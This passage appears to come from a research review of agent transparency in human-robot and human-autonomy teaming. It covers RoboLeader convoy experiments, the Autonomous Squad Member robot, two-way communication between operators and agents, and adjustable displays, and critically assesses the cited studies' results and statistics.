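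The kind of mistake probably explains much of the difference. RoboLeader's reason named the outdated fact, so a participant who read "dense fog" could remember the commander's message that the fog had cleared. In the Australian task, participants had to notice that a symbol was missing from a calculation. The convoy participants also accepted over 90 per cent of correct detours when RoboLeader gave no reasons, which left little room for improvement.

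Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. The 2018 review describes the results with the fullest message as similar to those with no reason. That is roughly true of the averages, but individual results varied widely. Six of the 20 participants with the fullest message, the same number as in the other two groups combined, made no mistakes in 18 decisions. The other 14 accepted nearly four of the six wrong detours on average.

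"Complacency" may also be too harsh a word for some of these errors. Participants had been assured that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so anyone who lost track of the messages had good reason to accept it. At worst, the convoy would take an unnecessary detour. But all three groups received this assurance, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

### Time, awareness and trust

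Wright and colleagues expected participants to take longer when they had more to read, and treated unusually quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency. Average decision times were similar in all three groups, between 7.5 and 8.1 seconds. The group that saw only the reason was fastest when accepting wrong detours, taking about six seconds compared with eight or nine in the other groups, but it also made the fewest such errors. Speed therefore seems a poor measure of complacency here, since people can also decide quickly because they understand the situation or think they do.

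Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Eye tracking also showed no significant differences in pupil diameter, which tends to increase with mental effort, or in how often and how long participants' eyes rested on one point, although only 12 people in each group had complete recordings.

The results for situation awareness fit the SAT model poorly. In the model, an agent's reasons support comprehension, but the groups did not differ significantly on the comprehension questions. Participants who saw the fullest message were better at noticing their surroundings than those who saw only the reason, and scores for predicting what would happen next tended to rise with each addition to the message. Yet the group with the fullest message accepted more than twice as many wrong detours as the group with only the reason.

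The researchers suggest that participants with the fullest message paid more attention to their surroundings and less to the route. Another possibility is that the comprehension questions did not test whether participants had noticed that RoboLeader's information was out of date. Participants were asked why they had made their own choices, which a person can explain well without having noticed this.

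The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, participants who saw only the reason rated RoboLeader 54 on average, compared with 59 for those who saw no reason and 62 for those who saw the fullest message. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. Participants who saw the fullest message accepted 44 per cent of the wrong detours, compared with 19 per cent for those who saw only the reason.

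### Knowing about both routes

In the second experiment, the map also marked possible dangers on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they listed each danger and its weight in the recommendation (high, medium or low). The fullest message also gave the age of the information about each danger.

| RoboLeader's message | Correct detours accepted | Wrong detours rejected | d′ | c |
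|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| **Reasons and weights** | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| **Reasons, weights and age of information** | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Participants who received the fullest message accepted the most wrong detours, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between the groups.

Across the two experiments, among participants who did not see the agent's reasons, those who knew about both routes rejected 83 per cent of the wrong detours, while those who knew about only one rejected 46 per cent. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even without the agent's reasons.

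But participants who knew about both routes also rejected 31 per cent of the correct detours, compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment. Their d′ was almost the same (1.5, up from 1.4), but they leaned slightly towards rejecting recommendations, whereas participants in the first experiment had leaned towards agreeing. The additional information mostly made them less willing to take a detour, whether or not RoboLeader was right. The researchers later acknowledge that the extra icons gave participants more reasons to reject a recommendation than to accept it.

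Overall accuracy was therefore no better. Participants in the second experiment averaged about 13.3 correct decisions out of 18. Accepting every detour without reading anything would have given 12. In the first experiment, participants who saw only the reason averaged 15.7.

Longer explanations may also be less useful for this kind of mistake. When RoboLeader gave fog as its only reason, the participant could reject the detour based on a message that the fog had cleared. When it listed a bomb, a sniper and fog, the participant had to work out whether the other dangers still justified the detour, then compare them with the dangers on the alternative route. The weights showed how RoboLeader had judged the dangers, but the participant still had to redo the comparison with the commander's information.

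The other measures gave mixed evidence about effort. Decisions took 11 to 13 seconds on average, several seconds longer than in the first experiment. Participants with the fullest message found about 40 targets in the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw reasons without ages, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But participants who saw reasons had smaller pupils than those who did not, which suggests that the reasons reduced mental effort. This evidence is weak because pupil size also depends on lighting and viewing distance, and each group had different people in it. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly.

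### Does it depend on who is prone to complacency?

Before the missions, participants filled in the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation that is meant to identify people likely to monitor it poorly. The researchers split them at the median into high and low scorers.

The two halves did not differ significantly in how many wrong detours they rejected in the first experiment, but low scorers rejected more in the second. This gap appeared only among participants who saw reasons, and it was largest with the fullest message. The 2018 review concludes that the reasons seemed to hurt people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

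That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The gap between high and low scorers did not vary significantly with RoboLeader's message. The groups were also small, with only five low scorers among the participants who saw reasons and weights. The second experiment supports a difference between high and low scorers, but it does not establish that the reasons caused it.

It is also unclear whether the questionnaire measured complacency in this task. In the second experiment, high scorers also rejected more of the correct detours and rated RoboLeader lower for usability and trust. A complacent person should accept too much advice, whether right or wrong. High scorers did worse at both parts of the task, so they may have found it difficult for some reason other than complacency.

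Other abilities mattered in one experiment but not the other. In the first, people who were good at mentally rotating objects chose routes more accurately. In the second, mental rotation made no significant difference, but people who were good at orienting themselves chose more accurately, and people with better working memory accepted fewer wrong detours. The researchers compared several abilities with many outcomes, so some of these links may be due to chance. The results are too inconsistent for designers to use in deciding which operators should see less of an agent's reasoning.

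### Was the time stamp ambiguous?

Wright and colleagues think the age of the information caused trouble because it was ambiguous. They told participants that the number showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but not how to use it, so participants could reasonably have drawn different conclusions. For example, a four-hour-old report of fog may well be out of date, but a roadside bomb reported at the same time could still be there if nobody has removed it.

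The age of a report can still be useful, as it would have been to the harbour operator with the old storm data. The convoy participants had less use for it because their commander had already told them in messages whether each danger had cleared. They had to interpret an extra number that didn't help them reach the answer.

The first experiment gives some evidence that the time stamp confused participants because it was ambiguous, rather than because they had too much to read, which is the main alternative explanation. The time stamp added only one number to a short message. Participants who saw it did not take significantly longer to decide and, if anything, felt less time pressure than those who saw only the reason. Ambiguity could also explain why the results varied widely. Some participants may have ignored the number or interpreted it sensibly and made no mistakes, while others may have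 deferred to RoboLeader because they didn't know what the number meant.

However, this evidence is indirect, since the performance measures do not show how participants interpreted the number. The number may instead have made RoboLeader more persuasive. "Dense fog, one hour" sounds more precise than "dense fog" and could suggest that somebody had checked recently. The higher trust ratings in this group fit that explanation equally well. If so, participants should have accepted wrong detours more often when the information was one hour old than six hours old. Comparing their errors by the age shown would be a first test.

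Overload is harder to rule out in the second experiment, where the fullest message gave an age for every danger and participants found fewer targets. But the rise in wrong acceptances in that experiment was not significant and may have been due to chance.

In both experiments, the fullest message contained more information and was also harder to interpret, so the results cannot show that giving an operator more of an agent's reasoning is harmful in general. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe the results more broadly in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, writing that performance fell and automation bias rose as reasoning transparency increased. The time stamp gave the age of RoboLeader's evidence without explaining how that age affected the recommendation, so it did not really add reasoning.

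A better test would vary ambiguity and message length separately. One group could see the same time stamp with a rule for using it, such as checking any fog report more than two hours old against the commander's messages. Another could see an equally long addition with an obvious meaning, such as "fog reported by the drone; not yet confirmed". If the rule restored the benefit of seeing the reason, ambiguity would be the likely cause. If the clear addition led to as many errors as the time stamp, message length would be a more plausible cause.

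## A squad robot that reports its own state

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for infantry on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. Unlike RoboLeader, which makes recommendations, it chooses its own actions, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or taking cover. A display shows its human teammates what it is doing.

The robot's goals can conflict. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, its software takes into account the surroundings, the results of past actions, the remaining resources and the state of the squad. It then ranks what the designers call "motivators", such as completing the mission or staying able to do later ones. Suppose a field of boulders lies between the robot and the rally point. Crossing it would drain the battery, while going round would take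 ten minutes longer. The robot crosses if saving time ranks above saving power, and otherwise goes round.

### Watching without deciding

In the IMPACT and convoy experiments, participants had to respond to the agent's proposals, but the squad robot acts without waiting for a response. A soldier walking beside it is mostly looking for threats and may have only a second or two to look at the display.

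Most of these glances require no action because the robot is doing something sensible. The display becomes useful when the robot is making a mistake or when the soldier's plans depend on the robot. For example, the squad might need to wait if the robot will be ten minutes late with their ammunition.

Researchers mostly measured participants' awareness of the robot, along with trust and workload. They couldn't calculate a hit rate or a correct rejection rate because the robot gave no advice to accept or reject.

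### What the display shows

In the later experiments, icons for the robot's plan, main motivator and predicted outcomes appear together in the upper left corner of the screen. The researchers call this an "at a glance" module and tested its icons with users beforehand. The rest of the screen shows the robot's location, its resources and what it has detected nearby.

The display also shows what activity the robot has detected the squad doing. If the soldiers have taken cover but the icon shows them marching, a soldier can see that the robot may be about to walk into the open. The robot's location on the map would not reveal this until it had started moving.

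The motivator appears as a single icon, such as one for time. The icon is quick to read but leaves out most of the reasoning. In the boulder field, it would show that time ranked first, but not what time outranked or by how much.

The predictions cover the robot's resource use and arrival time. Uncertainty appears as an aura around the icons for things the robot has detected, so it applies to the robot's inputs rather than its predictions.

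### An inconclusive first test

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of an earlier display on 45 students, in three groups of 15. The students watched an icon of the robot follow a set path across a map and had no threats to look for. The first group saw the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications, each marked green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured zones where shelling, terrain or radio conditions would help or harm the robot. The third group saw all of this, plus the robot's predicted state at the end of the route and markings for uncertain zones.

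The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the four awareness questions used to compare all three. A combined test of these questions was statistically significant, but follow-up tests found no significant differences between individual groups. A separate comparison of the two fuller displays found no difference either.

When asked why a resource had fallen, the first group scored 31 per cent, compared with 86 and 79 per cent for the other two. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the main comparison because the first display never showed the hazards. The exclusion was fair, since the result mostly confirms that people cannot report hazards they were not shown.

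The predictions were also unlikely to help people answer the questions, which covered matters such as which resources were green, which had last fallen and what hazard the robot had just passed through. The third display predicted the robot's state at the end of the route, but no question was about that.

When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icon. None named the predicted status or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the predictions looked too similar to the current status, and that people given a lot of information fell back on the most basic parts of it. But the students also had little reason to use the predictions, since nobody asked about them and they had no plans to make.

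Trust rose only in the second group, from an average of 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale from 11 to 77. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the first group and from 61.5 to 60.1 in the third. The difference in how trust changed was barely significant (p = 0.045), no two groups differed significantly, and another trust questionnaire found no such pattern. The second and third groups finished less than a point apart, so their changes differed largely because they started at different levels. The researchers say the results are better treated as a pilot study.

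### Adding the robot's predictions

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) ran a stronger test in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. Their 60 participants monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each participant used all four displays, in varying orders.

The researchers also changed what each level contained:

| Step | 2015 test | 2017 experiment |
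|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | Robot's resources | Robot's goal, location, resources, surroundings and view of the squad |
| **Adds Level 2** | Helpful and hazardous zones | Main motivator |
| **Adds Level 3** | Predicted resources and uncertainty | Predicted resources and arrival time |
| **Adds uncertainty** | Not tested separately | Auras around detected objects |

So information about the surroundings moved from Level 2 to Level 1. The second group in 2015 and the participants who saw "Levels 1 and 2" in 2017 had quite different displays, although mostly the same team designed both.

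The 2017 participants answered questions about the robot's reasons more accurately when the display included predictions than when it included only Levels 1 and 2. The 2018 review gives an effect size (η²) of 0.061, so the display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, conventionally a medium effect. Participants also predicted the robot's future state more accurately with the predictions than with either of the simpler displays. The review's other effect size for awareness, 0.066, probably refers to this result. Scores on questions about the robot's current state did not differ significantly.

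Predictions improved comprehension, which is strange because the SAT model assigns comprehension to Level 2. The review does not report a similar gain from adding the motivator. A single icon may have been too brief an explanation. A soldier who sees only that "resources" ranked first might not understand what that means, but a forecast that the battery will be nearly empty on arrival shows why the robot is saving power.

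The improvement in prediction is less surprising, since the display showed participants much of the answer. Someone who has just seen a forecast of the battery level can repeat it without working anything out. Participants still had to notice and remember the forecast while looking for threats, though, and being able to do that is useful in this job.

Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further. The review concludes that the extra detail was unnecessary for this task. This is plausible because the people watching the squad robot had no plan to reject, whereas participants in the IMPACT experiments could use a warning to decide which plan to reject.

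Trust was also highest when the display showed the predictions without the auras. It was significantly higher than with either simpler display (η² = 0.097), and slightly but not significantly higher than with the auras added. These ratings do not show that trust was better calibrated, because the researchers compared displays rather than robots of different reliability.

Participants did not report a higher workload with the fuller displays or find them harder to use. But Selkowitz and colleagues report more "cognitive processing" with the higher-level displays, so participants may have done more mental work without feeling more burdened. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* also reports that awareness and trust were best with predictions, but it may be an earlier account of the same experiment, so it should not count as a replication.

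### When the robot makes mistakes

Most research on transparency had used agents that made no mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). The squad-robot project's last experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), varied both the robot's reliability and how much it explained. Participants looked for targets while watching simulated squads cross a training course. The simulated soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the unreliable robot sometimes misread an event and did the wrong thing.

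After seeing an error, participants rated the robot as less reliable, even when it made no more errors. Their ratings recovered slowly, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less and rated it as less likeable, intelligent and safe. The Army Research Laboratory compares these participants with others who never saw an error, but everyone in the experiment was supposed to watch both reliable and unreliable robots, so the comparison is presumably with people who had not yet seen the unreliable one.

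A slow recovery in ratings after an error can be reasonable. Suppose an observer judges a robot only by its success rate. A robot that handles ten events correctly and then fails once has a rate of 91 per cent. Ten more successes raise it to 95 per cent, still below the perfect record it had before the error. The published accounts do not establish whether participants' ratings fell further than the success rate would justify.

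The lasting loss of confidence is harder to explain in this way, because more observations should make the observer surer of the robot's success rate. But after an error, the observer may also realize that they don't know what causes the robot to fail. Ten successes on open ground give little reason for confidence if the mistake happened near a building and the next part of the course has many buildings. An explanation that identified the cause could help, but the fuller explanations in this experiment apparently did not restore participants' confidence.

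However, both robots in the experiment showed their actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent one also showed the underlying logic of its decisions. The finding that reliability mattered more than transparency therefore applies to adding detail to an already informative display, and does not show that a robot needs no explanations. Participants could also spot the robot's errors by comparing it with soldiers who were always right, so explanations had less to add.

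In other settings too, transparency can affect how people see a robot. *Working with Industrial Cobots* describes an online study in which 124 people judged factory robots from videos. The robots seemed safer and more intelligent when they were more transparent.

In the squad-robot experiment, greater transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Wright thinks detailed information may therefore offset some effects of unreliability in specific tasks. Participants were right to trust the robot's collection of facts if it collected the right ones and then drew the wrong conclusion, but the extra trust was misplaced if it missed something important.

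### Awareness of the robot and performance of the team

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) summarise the work on this robot and IMPACT as showing that operators performed better as transparency increased. The IMPACT experiments support this, because participants chose better plans. The squad robot evidence comes mainly from participants' answers to questions. The 2018 review reports participants' awareness, trust and workload in the 2017 experiment, but not how many threats they found. Wright and colleagues did measure target detection, and found that neither transparency nor reliability affected it or participants' awareness.

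Participants in these experiments had no way to correct the robot, so better awareness of it could not have helped them much. A participant who realised that the robot had misread the squad could only watch the robot walk into the open. The researchers planned to add controls that would let people change the robot's priorities, which would make knowing those priorities more useful.

Looking at the display also takes time away from looking for threats. A soldier who knows the robot's battery level, motivator and arrival time has still done the job badly if they missed an ambush while reading. The lack of a difference in Wright and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring, but even their less transparent display contained a lot to read. Researchers should keep measuring whether soldiers miss threats, because Lakhmani (2019) later found, in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot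 Teaming*, that people liked robots that also asked them questions but missed more targets when working with them.

The awareness questions may change how people divide their attention. Participants who expect questions about the robot have a reason to study its display, even when nothing on it affects what they should do. Soldiers on patrol would not have this reason and might look at the robot much less often. An experiment could avoid the problem by dropping the questions in some sessions and giving participants a control to stop or redirect the robot. Researchers could then count how many of its mistakes people corrected in time, how often they interrupted it unnecessarily, and how many threats they missed while doing so.

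## Transparency in both directions between human and agent

A soldier who sees that the squad robot has misread the squad needs a way to correct the robot. The original SAT model did not include such corrections because it covered only what an agent shows its operator. In 2018, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* expanded it into the dynamic SAT model, in which the agent also receives information about the operator's goals, reasoning and expectations. The literature calls this two-way exchange bidirectional transparency.

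Plans change during a mission, so an explanation that was accurate at the start can soon be out of date. The operator also often has information that the agent lacks, such as intelligence reports (Chen, 2021, *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*). When an agent takes on more of the work, both sides need to know who is doing what. According to the 2018 review, the new model is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input or at least interpret it. The agent in the IMPACT experiments could do neither, because it followed a script.

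### How a change spreads through a plan

The dynamic model divides an agent's decision-making into three parts that correspond to the original levels: goals and actions, reasoning, and projections. A change in one part can change the other two.

In the harbour example, the drone proposes an eastern detour on its way to film the tanker. The operator sees the western no-fly zone among the agent's reasons, knows from the port authority's call that the zone no longer applies, and tells the agent to drop that constraint. The western route takes 15 minutes each way.

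| | Goal and action | Reasoning | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First proposal** | Film for 10 minutes, fly east | Storm on the direct route, no-fly zone to the west | Arrive after 18 minutes, land with 24% battery |
| **Operator drops the constraint** | Film for 10 minutes, fly west | Storm on the direct route, west now open | Arrive after 15 minutes, land with 30% |
| **Drone falls behind** | Film for 5 minutes, keep flying west | Wind is slowing the drone | Arrive after 22 minutes, land with 21% |

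In the first row, the agent's goal of filming the tanker determines everything else. The goal makes the storm and the no-fly zone relevant, and it is why the agent predicts an arrival at the tanker. The 2018 review calls these influences, from goals to reasoning and projections, feed-forward loops.

The operator's correction enters at the reasoning stage. It leads the agent to choose a different route, which produces a new forecast.

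The last row shows feedback, which runs the other way. The drone takes 11 minutes to get halfway to the tanker instead of the projected 7.5, so the agent lowers its estimate of the drone's speed. At the new speed, ten minutes of filming would leave 16 per cent of the battery on landing, below the required reserve of 20 per cent. The agent therefore cuts the filming to five minutes and makes another forecast based on the new goal.

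A failed projection can also change the goal directly. In the 2018 review's example, a vehicle heading to a sign gets stuck in mud, and its goal becomes getting out.

The model is only a conceptual diagram and does not specify how an agent should calculate any of this, but it does mean that all three parts have to change together on the display. If the map showed the western route while the battery forecast still showed 24 per cent, the operator would be reading a forecast for a route the drone was no longer taking.

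### What the operator tells the agent

Wind and terrain also affect the agent's decisions, but the model gives the human a "privileged loop" into them. The operator can change the plan, question the agent's reasoning or correct its forecast at any time, but needs suitable channels to do so.

| What the agent needs to know | Harbour example | Possible channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Film the tanker before it leaves | A command, such as choosing a play |
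| **Priority** | Speed matters more than picture quality | A setting, such as a slider |
| **Constraint** | The western no-fly zone no longer applies | A spoken or typed message, or an edit to the map |
| **Availability** | The operator is busy with a craft near the pier | A "busy" button, or inference from behaviour |

Settings are precise, but they only cover what the designers thought of in advance. An operator can't use a speed slider to report a telephone call from the port authority. Language can express almost anything, but it is more ambiguous. The 2018 review suggested adding a chat box to the IMPACT simulation, and warned that this would require either extensive training for the operator or an agent that was good at reading natural language. The Pentagon's current contest for drone-control software takes the second option by requiring entries to accept spoken and typed orders.

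Inference takes no effort from the human. The squad robot, for example, watched the soldiers, classified what they were doing and displayed the result. But the same behaviour can have several explanations. A harbour operator who hasn't touched the drone's controls for five minutes may be satisfied with the plan, busy elsewhere or out of the room.

### Showing that the message got through

An operator's instruction to "ignore the no-fly zone" could mean this zone for this flight, this zone for the rest of the day, or every no-fly zone on the map. If the agent replies only "Understood", the operator cannot tell which meaning it has used.

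A better reply would restate the change and its consequences, for example "Western zone removed for this flight only. New route west, arrival in 15 minutes, battery on landing 30 per cent." The operator can check the scope of the change in the first sentence and its effects in the second. If the second drone also changed course, the reply should include that, because the operator may not have expected it.

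The operator can also be wrong. The port authority may have reopened a different zone, or the agent may have received a newer notice that closes the western one again. According to the 2018 review, two-way communication should let each side correct the other's mistakes, so the agent should display the conflicting notice before it replans. Midwood (2026) similarly proposes in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* that a fighter's flight-management system should identify ambiguity and ask the pilot for clarification.

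### Who is responsible for what

Teamwork transparency means showing the roles and responsibilities of the human and the agent, and who depends on whom. The 2018 review distinguishes this from information about the task, such as procedures, likely scenarios and constraints in the environment. For example, a message that a drone will arrive in 15 minutes is about the task, while a message that it will wait for the operator's approval before it descends is about teamwork. Without the second message, the operator might leave the drone circling until its battery runs low.

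A display can present the task very well and still not show who is responsible for what. Suppose the operator assumes that the planning agent is watching the fuel pier while the operator deals with the tanker, but the agent watches the pier only when the operator assigns it that job. Both could have accurate information about every vehicle while neither is watching the pier.

The problem is worse when responsibilities change during a mission. An agent that takes over a job because the operator is busy has to show when it takes over and when it hands the job back. Fixed roles need less display space, because the operator can learn them in training.

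### When the robot asks questions

Lakhmani tested part of this arrangement with 40 participants and a simulated robot. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside, identified people and vehicles, and warned the robot about intruders. Each participant completed four six-minute scenarios, which combined two kinds of display with two kinds of communication.

One display showed only the robot's goal, reasoning and prediction. The other also showed the robot's interpretation of the participant's goal, reasoning and prediction. In half the scenarios, the robot periodically asked participants to confirm their reasoning by clicking an answer.

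| Average per scenario | Robot asked questions | Robot did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct identifications, out of 28** | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| **Missed events** | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| **Rated intelligence, out of 5** | 3.91 | 3.67 |
| **Rated likeability, out of 5** | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. The questions did not significantly affect situation awareness, trust, workload or reaction time, although Lakhmani had expected them to increase all four. Participants apparently missed events because they were busy answering, and Lakhmani suggests that they might miss fewer if they answered aloud, which would leave their eyes and hands free.

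The questions reduced correct identifications only when the robot displayed just its own reasoning. Lakhmani thinks the fuller display itself took some attention, so participants who saw it had already lost the advantage of not being questioned. The questions may also have been easier to answer when the robot's view of the participant was already on the screen. The result was at the threshold of statistical significance, so it may have been due to chance.

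Showing participants the robot's view of them had no significant effect of its own. The effect on situation awareness came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.07 for both comprehension and prediction. But the dissertation gives the same F-values and p-values for these two measures in every comparison, which suggests that one set may be a copying error.

Participants might have ignored this display because the robot never misread them and they already knew their own goals. The display would have been worth checking if the robot had sometimes been wrong and a participant could have prevented an intrusion by correcting it. The experiment also did little to test teamwork transparency about roles, because the robot always searched and the human always watched the street.

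### When the robot has the last word

Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, used a similar task with 32 participants, but this time the robot could be wrong. When someone entered the area, the robot asked whether it had correctly identified the person and what they were doing. Participants either confirmed its assessment or chose a correction from three options.

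The exchange ended there for 15 participants, while for the other 17, the robot reviewed the answer and reported whether it agreed. Everyone completed one scenario with light traffic and one with heavy traffic.

| | No reply from robot | Robot replied |
|---|---|---|
| **People correctly identified** | 73% | 59% |
| **Armed people correctly identified** | 90% | 82% |
| **Time to identify an armed person in heavy traffic** | 4.0 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

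Only the difference in time was statistically significant. Wright and colleagues also treated the larger of the other differences as real, because the experiment had too few participants to detect them reliably. Those differences are weak evidence, since chance can easily produce a medium-sized difference between groups of 15 and 17.

The measures of workload conflicted. Participants who received replies blinked for longer, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort, but the other group reported more physical demand. The replies made no difference to situation awareness, how participants saw the robot, or trust, although the researchers had expected people to lose much of their trust in a robot that could disagree with them.

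Participants may not have minded the disagreement because their answers did not change the course of the simulation or their own task. A soldier whose robot rejected a correction and then walked into the open would probably react differently.

### What remains untested

Neither experiment tested the central idea of the dynamic model, that an operator corrects an agent, the agent changes its plan, and the operator sees the result. Lakhmani's robot made no mistakes about the human, and the corrections in the later experiment had no consequences. The experiments also did not test changes in responsibility during a mission or whether people volunteer useful information.

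Wright and colleagues write that earlier work had demonstrated the benefits of two-way over one-way communication, and cite the 2018 review as evidence, among other work. The review proposed those benefits but did not test them. The experiment by Wright and colleagues could not test them either, because both groups had two-way communication.

The 2018 review also suggests that two-way communication could reduce human bias, citing a 1997 flight-planning experiment. When the planning software made a poor recommendation, 36 per cent of the people who saw the recommendation before exploring on their own chose it. This is evidence that an early recommendation can mislead people. It would support two-way communication only if telling the agent about goals and constraints made operators think about the problem before they saw the agent's answer. That is plausible but would need to be tested separately.

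More recent work has not necessarily filled the gap with data. Midwood, for example, predicts that pilots would rely on automation more appropriately if the cockpit distinguished the system's inferences, its recommendations, the pilot's authorisation and the resulting action, but offers this as a proposition for future experiments.

### The price of keeping the agent informed

Even short questions add up when one person supervises many vehicles. If each of eight vehicles asks one question every two minutes, and each answer takes five seconds, the operator spends a third of their time answering. The agent should therefore ask only when the answer could change its plan. The call from the port authority was worth reporting because it saved the drone six minutes of flying.

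Designers also cannot assume that the operator will ask the agent questions. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which people guided a robot through a congested area. Most answered its questions, but none asked it any, because they thought they could judge its state from its performance.

A responsive agent may also seem to understand more than it does. Lakhmani's participants rated the robot as more intelligent when it asked questions, although the questions were not evidence of better judgement. Their trust ratings did not rise significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that they relied on it too much. But an operator who has explained a constraint to an agent may feel less need to check whether the new plan satisfies it.

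Inferring the operator's state avoids some of the questions but requires monitoring, which may extend to heart rate, eye movements and brain activity. Midwood points out that these signals are indirect and can reflect several processes. A raised heart rate might mean a pilot is overloaded, frightened or straining against acceleration.

The records also create a privacy problem. Midwood notes that military pilots may avoid health care when they fear losing permission to fly, and a cockpit that records their fatigue could raise the same fear. Midwood suggests studying whether pilots would accept monitoring more readily if the data used during a mission were kept strictly separate from medical and administrative decisions. A "busy" button would avoid most of these problems for simpler information, such as whether the harbour operator is available.

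### Is the agent a teammate?

The 2018 review describes agents as changing from tools into artificial teammates. The objection to this language is that it obscures who holds authority. Human teammates can share a decision and answer for it afterwards, but an agent cannot take responsibility this way. If the drone hits a helicopter in the reopened zone, investigators will need to know who on the team decided that the zone was open.

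How people see a robot may affect how responsible they feel. Wright and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. The study compared kinds of robot and did not test the word "teammate", so it supports the objection only indirectly.

Defenders of the model can reply that two-way communication does not imply equal authority. The operator can intervene in the agent's decisions at any point, while the agent can only inform the operator's decisions. The 2018 review also describes the human as "frequently the final authority".

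However, "frequently" allows exceptions, and the same review describes agents that can change their role and act autonomously to meet a goal. The dynamic model is compatible with human authority but does not guarantee it. Designers have to decide which actions need approval and what happens when the operator and the agent disagree.

Midwood is more explicit. The pilot keeps command and can override the system, except for safety functions authorised in advance, such as a response to sudden incapacitation. The cockpit would clearly show when the system is only advising, when it needs consent, and when it may act alone in an emergency. The harbour display could do the same in two lines: "Operator approves route changes" and "Drone returns without asking if its projected battery on landing falls below 20 per cent". The operator would learn more about their responsibilities from these lines than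 from hearing the drone called a teammate or a tool.

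## Adjusting how much is shown, and when

Operators need time to read an agent's reasons, forecasts, confidence figures and questions, and they have more time at some moments than at others. The harbour operator can study why the drone is taking a detour on a quiet afternoon, but may not read the same explanation once an unidentified craft turns towards the fuel pier. Time pressure can also build up during a single mission. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found the work relatively manageable with three drones but harder in the later phases, when they controlled more than six.

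### Does a fuller display help busy people?

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle with the Recommender's help. With less time, participants used its advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The high-transparency display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effects of time pressure.

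The display may still have helped people in a hurry. Suppose it raises accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent when people have 25 seconds, and from 78 to 83 per cent when they have 12. Both groups gain five points, though the hurried participants remain seven points behind. Hiding the extra information from them would make them less accurate.

In 2023, the same laboratory studied competing work by giving participants another task to do without automation. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency did not offset the harmful effect of the added task either. These experiments give designers a reason to look for something better than a fixed display, but they do not show that a busy operator should see less information.

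### Who or what changes the display

The operator can ask for more detail, the system can adjust how much it shows, or a rule can set the amount for each phase of a mission. Researchers usually call a display "adaptable" if the operator controls it and "adaptive" if the system does.

| Design | What triggers a change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **On demand** | The operator asks | The operator does not realise that they need the detail, or is too busy to ask |
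| **System-driven** | An estimate of the operator's trust or workload | The estimate is wrong, or the change distracts the operator |
| **Phase rule** | The mission enters a phase that the designers defined in advance | The phase is busier or quieter than usual, or the agent makes a mistake while its reasons are hidden |

### Letting the operator ask

An on-demand display lets operators skip details they do not want. It might also make them read more carefully, because people who ask for information presumably think it is worth the effort.

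Vered and colleagues (2020) compared people who could request details about an agent's advice with people who had to step through all the details in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, participants who could request details did so on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more than the other group, with similar accuracy. Their speed is unsurprising because the other group could not skip anything. A fairer comparison would be with a display that shows everything at once and lets people ignore what they don't need.

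The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues included that comparison. Each student worked with fixed low and high displays and also did 50 missions on which they could choose between the two. In one experiment, 73 students looked at the map for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty and then picked a display. In the other, 88 students started each mission with the low display and could switch to the high one at any time with a click.

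| | 73 students | 88 students |
|---|---|---|
| **Missions with the high display** | 39% | 43% |
| **Students who never chose it** | 12 | 21 |
| **Students who always chose it** | 4 | 12 |
| **Students who used both displays** | 57 | 55 |

Asking for more information only meant having more to read, but on most missions students didn't ask. They mainly asked when a mission looked hard. In the experiment with ratings, they gave an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10 to missions on which they chose the high display, and 3.9 to the others. Their choices did not differ significantly with risk. They chose the high display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones.

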